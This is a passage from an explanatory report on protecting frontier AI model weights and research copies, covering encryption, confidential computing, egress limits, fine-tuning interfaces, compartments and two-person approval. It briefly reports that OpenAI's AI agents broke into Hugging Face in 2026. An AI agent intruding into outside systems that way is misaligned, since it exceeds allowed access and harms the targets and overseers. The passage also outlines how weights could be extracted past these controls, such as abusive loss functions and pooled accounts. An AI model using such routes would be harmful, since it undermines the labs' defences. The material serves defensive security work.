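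Anthropic says these controls protect the weights of models under its ASL-3 standard, but it doesn't specify whether every checkpoint and fine-tune of those models gets the same protection. The place to check its current position is the appendix on weight security in its newer risk report, published in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks influenced that appendix.

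Encryption protects the stored files if someone gets past these barriers or steals a disk. Usually, the storage system encrypts each file with its own data key, and a key management service encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the service. A job that needs the weights sends the encrypted data key to the service, which checks the job's identity and permissions before returning a usable key. Someone who copies only the stored file therefore cannot run the model. RAND asks for 256-bit encryption from SL2 upwards, with all keys in a key management system.

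Separate keys also make it easier to get rid of old research copies. If each project has its own master key, destroying that key makes the project's files unreadable, along with their backups and any forgotten duplicates that are still encrypted. But at SL5, RAND rules out any way to recover a lost key, so a lab that loses one could permanently lose a checkpoint that took weeks to train.

### Protecting weights while a job uses them

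Encrypted storage doesn't protect weights from a job that has permission to decrypt them. A GPU normally needs decrypted weights to run calculations, and malware with administrator rights may be able to read them from the machine's memory.

Confidential computing can narrow this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine can't read. It also produces a signed statement of which code is running there, and the key service can refuse to release a key unless the statement matches approved code.

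RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing, which runs the model inside a protected area of the hardware, was a strategic next step for weight security, although it was not yet ready for production on GPUs. RAND requires the protected area to resist physical attack, generate the encryption key itself and keep the key inside. The area may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response.

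Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the hardware when they reviewed it for their March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depended on a trusted environment on the CPU, a separate processor. Manufacturers' threat models excluded physical attacks. Existing products also couldn't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks weights. The draft describes two possible remedies. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, doesn't rely on the CPU and checks the order in which tasks run. A lab could also allow only large blocks of GPU code that it has already checked. It wouldn't have to wait for chip makers, but this approach may be more complicated to build.

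Even without those gaps, confidential computing would suit production better than research. A production server can run the same code for weeks, which makes a thorough audit worthwhile. A researcher may change code several times a day, and an interpretability experiment has to output more than the model's response. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 facilities that only run trained models, shows the same trade-off. The design uses strict partitions and hardware that passes data in only one direction, but its software is fixed and its connectivity is limited.

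For research, the SL5 draft relies on the isolated weight enclaves described earlier. Each enclave has to fit in one physical facility, and a physical limit on its outbound connection should prevent theft even if other measures fail. Transfers too big for that limit have to travel on an encrypted drive, so moving a checkpoint to another site would take a courier, and training one model across several sites might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a reinforcement-learning run could have its updates physically delivered between sites once a day.

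### OpenAI's research infrastructure in 2024 and since

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company protected its research supercomputers in June 2024. It is a historical account, and the systems have changed since, but it shows how the separate controls fit together:

- **Identity.** Microsoft's Entra ID service checked who was logging in and flagged unusual logins.
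- **Job control.** Kubernetes, software that runs and manages jobs on a cluster, limited each job's permissions and network access. Some riskier tasks ran in gVisor, which isolates a program further from the machine it runs on.
- **Access approval.** An internal service called AccessManager handled requests. Access to storage with model weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. GPT-4 suggested narrow roles, so that staff had less reason to ask for broad ones.
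- **Network limits.** Jobs could connect only to approved internet addresses, and the network blocked everything else. Private links connected the weight storage to OpenAI's environment to reduce its exposure to the internet.

The approved list controlled where data could go, but the account mentions no cap on how much. OpenAI also allowed exceptions when research needed them, and used other controls to compensate. Exceptions are especially risky for research copies, because a team that needs one is often doing something the standard system doesn't support and may store its files in an unusual place. Anthropic had the same problem in 2025, when it listed reducing exceptions and bypasses as unfinished work. A lab should give every exception an owner and an expiry date, as it does for each copy in the registry.

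A month before that account, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed six measures, including trusted computing for AI chips and stronger network isolation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* (2025) mentioned stronger infrastructure and monitoring of AI agents in more general terms.

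OpenAI gave more detail in August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. Jobs that run untrusted code, including code written by a model, now need stronger isolation. OpenAI designed the new network controls so that a break-in to one job or supporting service wouldn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges and began to improve its security logs.

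OpenAI said these changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model that might have reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, were still on hold until staff could move them to the new environments. Adding isolation to a working research cluster is evidently expensive, which is a good reason to build it in from the start.

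The August account mainly covers what AI systems can reach. It doesn't describe how OpenAI stores checkpoints or say whether it caps outgoing data, so the 2024 account is still more useful on weight storage.

### How much an egress limit protects

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits in May 2025 and expects to eventually lower them enough that a thief would struggle to remove a model before someone noticed. Like the cap in the SL5 draft, these limits work because the weights are much larger than most legitimate output, such as text and test scores. Setting up the limits also forced the company to find out how data left its systems, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic's 2025 and early 2026 reports don't give the rates.

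The table shows how long a thief would need to move various files under two transfer limits. The first, 10 megabits per second, is illustrative. The second, 400 KB an hour, is RAND's example for a server where researchers can run any code on the weights. The first three rows are for copies of a trillion-parameter model. The times are calculated, not measured, and assume the thief can use each limit in full.

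| File | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | 130 days | 4,000 years |
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 18.5 days | 570 years |
| 4-bit weights | 0.5 TB | 4.6 days | 140 years |
| Small model with 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 3.6 hours | 4.6 years |
| Adapter | 2 GB | 27 minutes | 7 months |

At the faster rate, stealing the full 16-bit weights would take 18.5 days, but a security team may have much less time to notice a theft. RAND advises labs to set limits as if a model were at least ten times smaller than its size in memory, because a thief can compress the weights first and might not need all of them. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. With RAND's adjustment, the 2 TB model counts as 200 GB, which would take 44 hours to steal.

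At the full rate, a thief could copy out the small model in an afternoon and the adapter in less than half an hour. A thief who used only a tenth of the rate to avoid attention would need about six months for the 2 TB file, but only four and a half hours for the adapter, which would hardly show up in the traffic. An egress limit therefore protects large weights far better than small research copies.

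Stricter output limits only partly solve this. At SL4, RAND suggests that hardware should cap total output at about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kilobits per second, some 400 times slower than the first rate in the table. At that rate, an attacker could still copy out a 16 GB model in about two months. At SL5, RAND would allow up to 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network, enough for three 16 GB models, although several people would have to approve each transfer. RAND acknowledges that limiting output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

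RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were very useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The two sides may have had different systems in mind. A limit of 400 KB an hour allows roughly 65,000 words of results, which might suit a server that tests checkpoints but would be far too low for a cluster that produces training data for use elsewhere.

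A lab should therefore set a separate limit for each environment and keep valuable small copies where the limit is tightest. Each limit has to cover all connections together, since a thief could otherwise open many at once. For adapters and distilled models, the lab also needs to restrict where data can go and have someone review outgoing files.

### Fine-tuning without holding the files

RAND's SL3 requirements rule out direct read access to the weights, even for authorised staff, unless they work on an isolated network. The report offers three ways to let people work under that rule:

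- **Reviewed functions.** Staff can use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. An ordinary user sends text and gets text back.
- **Free code with limited output.** Researchers can upload any code and data to a secure server, but only a small amount of output can leave.
- **An isolated room.** Engineers can do anything with the weights on a computer or network with no outside connections, and no storage devices may enter or leave the room.

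The first option is harder to get right than it seems. In RAND's example, a function returns a single weight per call, but anyone who calls it enough times can copy the whole model.

The second needs a limit on total output as well as on each person's output. RAND suggests that each researcher could get 1 GB of output a month, with the number of accounts capped at, for example, 50. One researcher would need more than 40 years to extract a 0.5 TB compressed model, but all 50 accounts together could do it in ten months, so an attacker who took over enough of them might succeed. The combined allowance of 50 GB a month is also much looser than another of RAND's examples, a yearly limit of 1% of the weights' size, which would be 20 GB for a 2 TB model.

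Tinker, a commercial service from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that fine-tuning can work through a set of functions. The researcher writes an ordinary Python script that runs on their own computer, and the service does the heavy computation on its GPUs. A typical run has four steps:

1. The script calls `forward_backward` with a batch of training examples. The service runs the model on them, measures its error and works out how each trainable weight should change.
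2. The script calls `optim_step`, and the service applies those changes.
3. The script repeats these steps, and calls `sample` whenever the researcher wants to see what the model now writes.
4. The script calls `save_state`, and the service saves the checkpoint in its own storage.

The researcher controls the data, the method and the order of the steps without a copy of the weights. In a lab, the same design would let the training service register every checkpoint when saving it. Tinker's save function has an optional expiry time, which the lab could set to match the expiry date in the registry. If AI agents also used these functions, a compromised agent could waste computing time or damage a fine-tune but would have no weight file to copy.

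Thinking Machines' Tinker offers models such as Llama and Qwen, whose weights are already public, and its documentation from October 2025 explains that users can download what they train. Tinker wasn't built to keep weights secret from its users, so a lab that wanted such an interface to protect its weights would have to remove the download function. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* describes creating an adapter as the usual way to start a run. In October 2025, full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, was still only planned.

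Custom loss functions are a less obvious risk. A loss function is the formula that measures a model's error, and Tinker lets users write their own. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract weights from a system that runs any loss function and returns the result. For example, if the function runs on the system that holds the weights, someone could write one that returns the value of a weight instead of an error. RAND's proposal avoids this by calculating the loss outside the system. The system sends the output of the model's final layer to the researcher's computer, which works out the error and returns corrections for the system to pass back through the model.

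That design sends out more data. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full set of 2-byte scores takes 200 KB for each token of text, so a limit of 400 KB an hour would allow scores for only two tokens an hour. A lab could instead offer a set of reviewed loss functions that run inside the secure system and return only an average error. It could review unusual loss functions individually.

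A lab could probably adapt existing software to run inside its own enclave. AgentScope, an open-source project, documents a server called TuFT with the same kind of training and saving functions. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows a script connecting to a server at an address the user chooses. The lab's security team would have to review such software first, because these tools weren't written to resist a dishonest researcher.

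### Work that still needs the weights themselves

Some research doesn't fit into a fixed set of functions. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives users full access to the weights, so it doesn't satisfy any of RAND's three options unless it runs in one of the protected environments. The table lists three kinds of work that are likely to need such an environment, with proposals in the last column.

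| Work | Why fixed functions aren't enough | How to reduce the need for real weights |
|---|---|---|
| New architectures | The training service supports only the model structures it knows | Develop the design on small models and move to the enclave for large runs |
| Low-level optimisation | Engineers have to change how the hardware stores and multiplies the weights | Test speed on random numbers in the same arrangement, and use real weights only to check accuracy |
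| Some interpretability | Researchers need to read or alter the model's internal activity at places they can't predict | Offer reviewed functions for common measurements, and keep free access for the rest |

Optimisation is probably the easiest of these to change. The speed of most GPU code depends much more on the size and layout of the weights than on their values, so an engineer can work for weeks on a worthless model with the same size and layout. The final accuracy test can then run on the real weights as a reviewed job that returns only scores.

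Interpretability is harder because its raw data is so large. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 16,384 numbers per token, recording them all at 2 bytes per number takes about 3.3 MB per token. A researcher with RAND's monthly allowance of 1 GB could take out the data for about 300 tokens, or roughly a page of text. The analysis therefore has to happen inside the enclave, and only the results leave. This requires more computers in the enclave, as well as charting and statistics software that the security team has approved.

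Approving the software is itself a lot of work. At SL4, RAND would allow only trusted applications to run on machines with access to the weights, and it expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code. The lab would have to put very significant effort into securing those platforms or build its own. An isolated room avoids some of that work, since engineers can run any code there, but RAND considers it more expensive and harder to scale. Staff have to travel to the room, so a team spread over three cities would need either three rooms or frequent trips between cities.

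A lab can estimate these drawbacks in advance. The job scheduler's records for a typical month should show how many jobs only fine-tune, sample from or test a model in a standard way. Those can move to an interface first. The lab can use the remaining jobs to work out how much enclave space it needs, and ask their owners which tools they can't work without. When space is short, the lab also has to decide whose work moves first. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research in its 2026 migration, which kept the delays from falling hardest on that work.

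## Limiting each copy to the people who need it

After moving weights into central stores, a lab still has to decide who may use each copy and how. For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

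### Least privilege, roles and compartments

Least privilege is the principle that people, programs and AI agents should have only the permissions they need for their work. For example, someone who only sends test prompts to a checkpoint shouldn't be able to download it.

With role-based access, the lab defines roles such as "fine-tuning researcher" or "storage administrator", attaches permissions to each role and assigns people to roles. This saves a lot of work, but roles are often too broad. If the fine-tuning role gives access to every fine-tuned model in the lab, a researcher who works on a small customer-service model can also read the strongest model's weights.

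A need-to-know compartment is a group of assets open only to people whose current work requires them. Two researchers with the same role and seniority can therefore have access to different models. A lab needs both compartments and roles, because the compartment determines which copies a person can reach and the role determines what they can do with them. Under the principle of least privilege, either is too broad if it grants more access than a person's work requires.

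### Granting access and taking it away

The following procedure is a proposal. It uses the invented Heron model from the registry example, which a team is fine-tuning to write better code.

1. **Define the project.** Record its purpose, owner and end date. "Fine-tune Heron for coding until 15 January" is specific enough to judge a request against, while "Heron research" would justify almost anything.
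2. **List its copies.** The project needs one Heron checkpoint and the fine-tunes that come from it, so Heron's other checkpoints stay closed to the team. Any copy that a project job writes joins the list automatically.
3. **Grant access for a fixed period.** Each grant names a person, the copies, the permitted actions and an end date. Six researchers might be able to fine-tune through an interface for 60 days, and two engineers might be able to open the files in an enclave for a week.
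4. **Review the list every month.** The owner confirms who still needs access. Anyone who hasn't used theirs for 30 days loses it unless they give a reason.
5. **Remove access when people change teams.** The personnel system should trigger this on the day of the move.

The last step, revoking access, is easy to neglect because a researcher who keeps old permissions has no reason to complain. After four projects, they may be able to open four sets of weights. Expiry dates limit this buildup, since a 60-day grant ends even if everyone forgets about it. RAND's SL3 prohibits persistent access for the same reason and requires people to renew their permissions periodically.

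Removing a person's access should also end their running jobs and cancel any keys saved in scripts. This doesn't delete copies the person has already made, so the lab also has to check the registry for copies that person owns. If a merged model combines weights from two compartments, only people who belong to both should be able to open it until the two compartments' owners agree on a different rule.

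AI agents need their own access grants. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities. An agent that scores one checkpoint should be able to read that checkpoint until the job ends, but it shouldn't inherit all of its user's access.

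### How headcount changes the risk

The earlier calculation of how likely a lab is to leak at least one of its many copies also works for people. If each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of being compromised in a year, whether through a stolen password, a bribe or their own dishonesty, the chance of at least one compromise is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table uses a chance of 1% per person, which is an illustration and not a measurement.

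| People with access | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Average number of compromises |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 3 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.2 |

Better devices and training could also lower the figure. If they cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure for 300 people would be 26% too.

Granting access for shorter periods also reduces the risk. If 120 people each have access for three months, they add up to 30 person-years, which again gives a risk of 26% if the risk builds up evenly over time. That assumption is fair for stolen passwords but poor for a dishonest researcher, who could copy the file on the first day.

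As with the copies, the formula assumes that compromises are independent, but a single phishing campaign can compromise a dozen people at once. For the same value of *p*, this clustering usually makes a year with no compromises more likely, but it means more compromises in a bad year.

Attackers choose their targets, so if a lab cuts its access list from 300 people to 30, they may concentrate on those 30. If that raised each person's chance of being compromised to 3%, the chance that at least one of them is compromised would be 60%, compared with 26% for the original 300. The people who keep access therefore need better protection than they had before.

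### OpenAI's "information tents"

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its internal security. The changes included stricter control of sensitive information and more vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a rival model that January.

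The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes OpenAI's practice of "information tenting", which limits employees to the projects they have clearance for. When OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI said the measures were part of a broader investment in security and were not a response to a specific incident.

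City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the tents separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. One person told the *Financial Times* that access was at first all or nothing, and that OpenAI later became more selective about what it shared with each person. The later approach is safer as well as more convenient, because an all-or-nothing rule gives everything to anyone who needs one file.

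These articles all draw on the same newspaper story, so they aren't independent evidence. They also say more about who could discuss a project than about who could open its checkpoints. A lab could keep a project secret from most of its staff and still leave the weights in a folder that the whole research department can read. OpenAI's 2024 account, described earlier, is better evidence about who can open the files because it reports narrow roles and expiring access to weight storage.

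### Why research ideas are harder to contain than weights

Tents restrict conversation because some of a lab's most valuable secrets are ideas. The RAND study of "algorithmic insights" by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These ideas exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a lab can't secure them all in one place. Some of the most important take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in the study's expert workshop said such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, which no egress limit would stop.

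Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, but stealing a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it.

The study recommends compartments as the main defence and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. It illustrates them with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data but doesn't need the recipe itself.

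| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gets by taking over her account or her team's systems |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | She reads the recipe in a secure internal repository open to all staff | The full recipe and other teams' secrets |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
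| ISL3 | A cleared researcher writes a summary without the secret details and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, and repeated requests to other teams raise an alert |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden marker and is encrypted with her compartment's own key | The same, and investigators can trace a leaked copy |
| ISL5 | An administrative office passes on her request, and the answer arrives on a physical drive | Only her compartment's material; each other compartment needs a separate operation |

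Likewise, someone who asks for a research checkpoint often needs only a fact about it, such as its score on a test, which a colleague who already has access can supply. The ISL3 measures are also easy to apply to research copies. They include a codename for each compartment, a list of authorised people, a separate confidentiality agreement and software that enforces the list.

A lab can protect its weights and its ideas at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its ideas only at the second. This combination is attractive for a lab mainly worried about stolen checkpoints, because staff can still talk fairly freely about models whose files they can't open. But protecting weights and protecting ideas aren't completely separate, since someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind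 them.

### What compartments did for the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known test of compartments in research. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. Most of the more than 100,000 workers didn't know they were helping to make a bomb until the United States used one in August 1945. A machine operator at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could not have described the weapon to a spy. Germany seems to have learned little about the project, although compartments were only one reason.

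Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test in 1949 used a close copy of the American design. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted that scientists be free to discuss their work across groups, which probably helped the spies. But Fuchs worked on the bomb's detonation himself, so even a strict need-to-know rule would have let him see much of what he gave away. Such rules limit how much one insider can take, but they can't stop an insider from taking what they need for their own job.

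Scientists also complained that the rules slowed them down. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to work on the bomb, argued that the rules caused delays by preventing people from combining what they knew. Richard Feynman later recalled that a group of technicians at Los Alamos took nine months to solve three problems when they didn't know what the calculations were for. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Groves, however, thought compartments sped up the work by keeping people to their own tasks.

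The comparison fits research ideas better than weights. Fuchs could carry the essentials of a bomb design in his head or in a few pages of notes, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. But the Soviet Union needed years and huge factories to use what it learned, while a thief with a finished model needs only suitable computers to run it.

### The costs for AI safety

Experts in the study of research ideas mostly agreed that strong security is expensive and that it is needed against capable attackers, but they disagreed about whether it is worth the cost in a particular organisation. Compartmentalising access can also make AI safety harder by preventing people from finding out that a model is dangerous.

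The most direct drawback of these limits is that safety researchers may be unable to inspect the models they study. They often compare many models, so they need access to many compartments. If a study needs ten models, and each owner has an independent 90% chance of replying within a week, the chance that all ten do so is 35%. Having one senior approver for safety work across all compartments would avoid most of that delay. Reviewed interfaces can handle many of the experiments, as RAND notes in its discussion of headcounts. For work that needs the weights themselves, a lab could reserve some of the limited access slots for safety staff.

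Compartments also leave fewer people able to notice a problem. By the same headcount formula, if each person who works with a model has a 1% chance of spotting and reporting a particular fault, 300 people have a 95% chance of catching it, but 30 people have only a 26% chance. Feynman described an example at Oak Ridge, where workers stored uranium solutions in a way that risked a nuclear chain reaction because nobody had told them that one was possible. Los Alamos insisted on explaining the danger, and the plant changed its design.

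The best reply is that people rarely need the weights file to notice a fault. A lab can restrict the files to 30 people and still let 300 prompt the model or read its test results. Helpful-only models are an exception, because prompting them is itself risky. The reply is also weaker if the lab restricts access to ideas as strictly as access to weights, because colleagues then can't discuss what they see.

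Outside reviewers can make up for some of the lost oversight. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given researchers from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. That access need not include the weights, because many employees can't reach them either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include protected whistleblower channels from ISL2 upwards. A compartment's confidentiality agreement should state plainly that staff may use them.

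Slow approvals can also defeat the purpose of the compartment. A researcher who has waited a week may ask a friend with access to copy the checkpoint to another server, where the copy has no expiry date and no list of permitted users. Telling people not to do this is unlikely to be enough if approvals stay slow.

A lab can speed up access requests by automatically approving routine ones for less sensitive copies and promising an answer on the rest within a working day. In an emergency, it could immediately grant a few hours of access through an interface and review the reasons afterwards. It should also compare the median wait in each compartment with the number of unregistered copies that scans find there. If the compartments with the longest waits also have the most unregistered copies, adding reviewers will probably improve security more than adding rules.

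## Requiring a second person to approve access

Two-party control is meant to stop anyone from opening the weights alone. Even on a short access list, one person may be dishonest, or a thief may have taken over someone's account. The US military has developed the most detailed version of this control, for nuclear weapons.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task, so a guard who can't tell proper maintenance from sabotage doesn't count as the second person.

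The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) applied the rule through "no-lone zones", areas where nobody was allowed to be alone. A violation occurred as soon as a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they did anything. Team members were allowed to lose sight of each other briefly if the task required it. Each had to act immediately to stop a wrong procedure. Two people with only interim certification couldn't form a team.

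Another Air Force rule is especially relevant to software. People who controlled entry to a no-lone zone couldn't count as the second team member for anyone inside, presumably because someone at the door can't see what happens at the weapon.

With most approval software, the approver reads a request and clicks a button, and the requester can then use the files unsupervised. This one-time approval helps against stolen accounts and suspicious requests, but it does much less against a researcher who has a good reason to open a checkpoint and also plans to steal it.

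A lab could follow the nuclear rule more closely by having each session watched by a second researcher who could end it. That would double the staff time, and the second person would have to understand the code well enough to notice a theft. Continuous watching is therefore best kept for rare, risky actions, such as carrying weights out of an enclave on a drive or changing the master encryption keys.

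### How the checks decayed at Minot

In August 2007 a US bomber flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, and nobody involved knew the warheads were aboard. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, traces the mistake to a change of plan in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). The bomber was due to carry two pylons, each holding six missiles without warheads. Staff swapped one pylon for another in the movement plan, but the documents that crews used each day still listed the original, which nobody had prepared for the flight.

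Four groups should have caught the error. The crew that opened the storage facility didn't check the missiles properly, and the convoy crew, the crew chief and the aircrew didn't follow their procedures. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, an officer in the aircrew inspected only one pylon, the harmless one. The missiles then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew there checked them properly and found the warheads.

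The Defense Science Board found that the procedures had been weakening for years:

- The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but crews had started connecting the tow vehicle while it was under way.
- Crews had once marked harmless missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones. At Minot this had shrunk to a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon.
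- The Air Force had stopped requiring a signed record, with serial numbers, each time bomber weapons passed from one crew to the next.
- Some crew members didn't think that the instruction to "verify" a payload required them to look at it.

Nobody above the base's own command had adequately reviewed these changes, and inspections had missed them.

If four independent checks each miss one error in ten, only one error in 10,000 gets past all four. At Minot the checks weren't independent, because the crews all believed the missiles were harmless. Nobody was trying to steal anything, so the incident is better evidence of how checks decay than of how well they stop a thief.

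The same mistake could easily happen in a lab. If the registry wrongly lists a late checkpoint as an old test model, the requester and the approver will both read that entry and think the request is harmless. The approval screen should therefore show the file's hash and recent test results as well as the requester's description. The hash serves the same purpose as the serial number that crews at Minot no longer had to record.

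### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for its system administrators. He told Congress that the NSA had at least 1,000 of them, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013).

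Press reports described the rule in two ways. A report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) referred to a second check on each attempt to access sensitive information, which could mean one-time approval. Another report, quoted by Schneier in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, said that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, which is closer to the nuclear rule. Alexander also said that entering a server room now required two people and that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

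Three years later the work was unfinished. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the agency's 40 security measures. The NSA had fully carried out two and partly carried out two more, including two-person access to data centres. The auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, which would let anyone in the room reach equipment unrelated to their task. The agency also hadn't fully introduced technology to monitor its privileged users.

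In 2019 the NSA's inspector general was still finding data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls (Defense One, 2019). An AI lab has far fewer sites to fix, but the NSA had strong reasons to act and still took years. A lab's announcement that it has adopted two-party control is therefore weak evidence that the control covers every research cluster.

### How Anthropic's two-party control works

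Anthropic proposed two-party control for AI in *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), comparing it to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. Nobody would have persistent access to "production-critical environments". Anyone who needed it would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic was still implementing the idea at the time.

By May 2025, Anthropic had automated the process for any employee who needs access to model weights:

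1. **The employee authenticates with a physical security key.** A stolen password is not enough without the device.
2. **The employee gives a justification.** The approver can judge it, and an investigator can later compare it with what the employee did.
3. **A second person authorises the request when the employee makes it.** Approval given last month for a different task doesn't count.
4. **The permission expires automatically after a limited period.**

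Anthropic expects requiring a second person's approval to make it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. The requirement also leaves fewer people with access at any moment, which makes monitoring easier. In April 2026, Anthropic added that privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour, which shortens the time stolen credentials remain useful.

If a second person must approve access, a dishonest researcher has to deceive or recruit a colleague. However, Anthropic places researchers who can request such access outside the scope of its ASL-3 standard.

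The 2023 proposal was meant to apply to all systems used to develop and train frontier models, which would include research clusters. But a lab could read "production-critical" as excluding a folder of old checkpoints. The 2025 description refers to "model weights", which is better, but it omits three things someone would need to know to judge the system: whether every fine-tune counts, who may approve a request and how long permission lasts.

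### How much a second approver helps

A simple model shows what the approver contributes:

Chance that a bad request succeeds = chance that someone makes it × chance that the approver passes it

The table assumes a 10% chance that someone makes a bad request for a particular model in a given year. It compares a careless approver, who approves half of all bad requests, with a careful one, who approves 2%. These figures are all illustrative. In the second row, the person keeps asking, up to ten times, and each request has the same independent chance of being approved.

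| | No approver | Approver passes 50% | Approver passes 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Up to ten attempts | 10% | About 10% | 1.8% |

On a single attempt, the careful approver reduces the risk 25 times as much as the careless one. Repeated attempts make the careless approver almost useless and the careful one only one-ninth as effective. A refusal should therefore alert the security team and be visible to the next approver.

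The requester also shouldn't choose the approver. Suppose that nine of a lab's ten approvers approve 2% of bad requests and the tenth approves 50%. A thief's request has a 6.8% chance of approval if the system picks the approver at random, but a 50% chance if the thief can choose and knows to choose the tenth.

Two approvers who each independently approve 50% of improper requests would together approve 25%. In practice, adding a second approver helps less than this, because each may assume that the other has read the request carefully, as the crews at Minot may have done.

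Bad requests are also rare, which makes careless approvers hard to identify. If one request in 5,000 is bad, someone who approves everything is right 4,999 times and may never learn of the mistake. A lab can measure how often approvers accept bad requests by sending them harmless fake ones that they should refuse. Ten are usually enough to distinguish someone who approves half of bad requests from someone who approves 2%. Showing that an approver is careful takes many more, because someone who refuses 50 fake requests in a row could still approve up to about 6% of bad requests.

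### Four ways approval fails for research copies

The failures below are likely, given how research clusters work, but labs don't appear to publish how often each occurs. The last column lists signs of each failure that a reviewer could look for in the access records.

| Failure | How it happens | How it shows in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex approval | An approver passes requests without reading them | Approvals within seconds, almost no refusals, the same justification pasted many times, or two people who always approve each other |
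| Emergency override | A researcher uses the emergency route to meet a deadline | Overrides with no matching incident, especially from one team or just before a launch |
| Service account | A program, such as a backup or evaluation tool, reads weights under its own account without approval | Reads with no matching request, or a program opening models it has never used before |
| Copying after an approved read | A job with permission to read a checkpoint also saves it elsewhere | One approval followed by a write about as large as the read |

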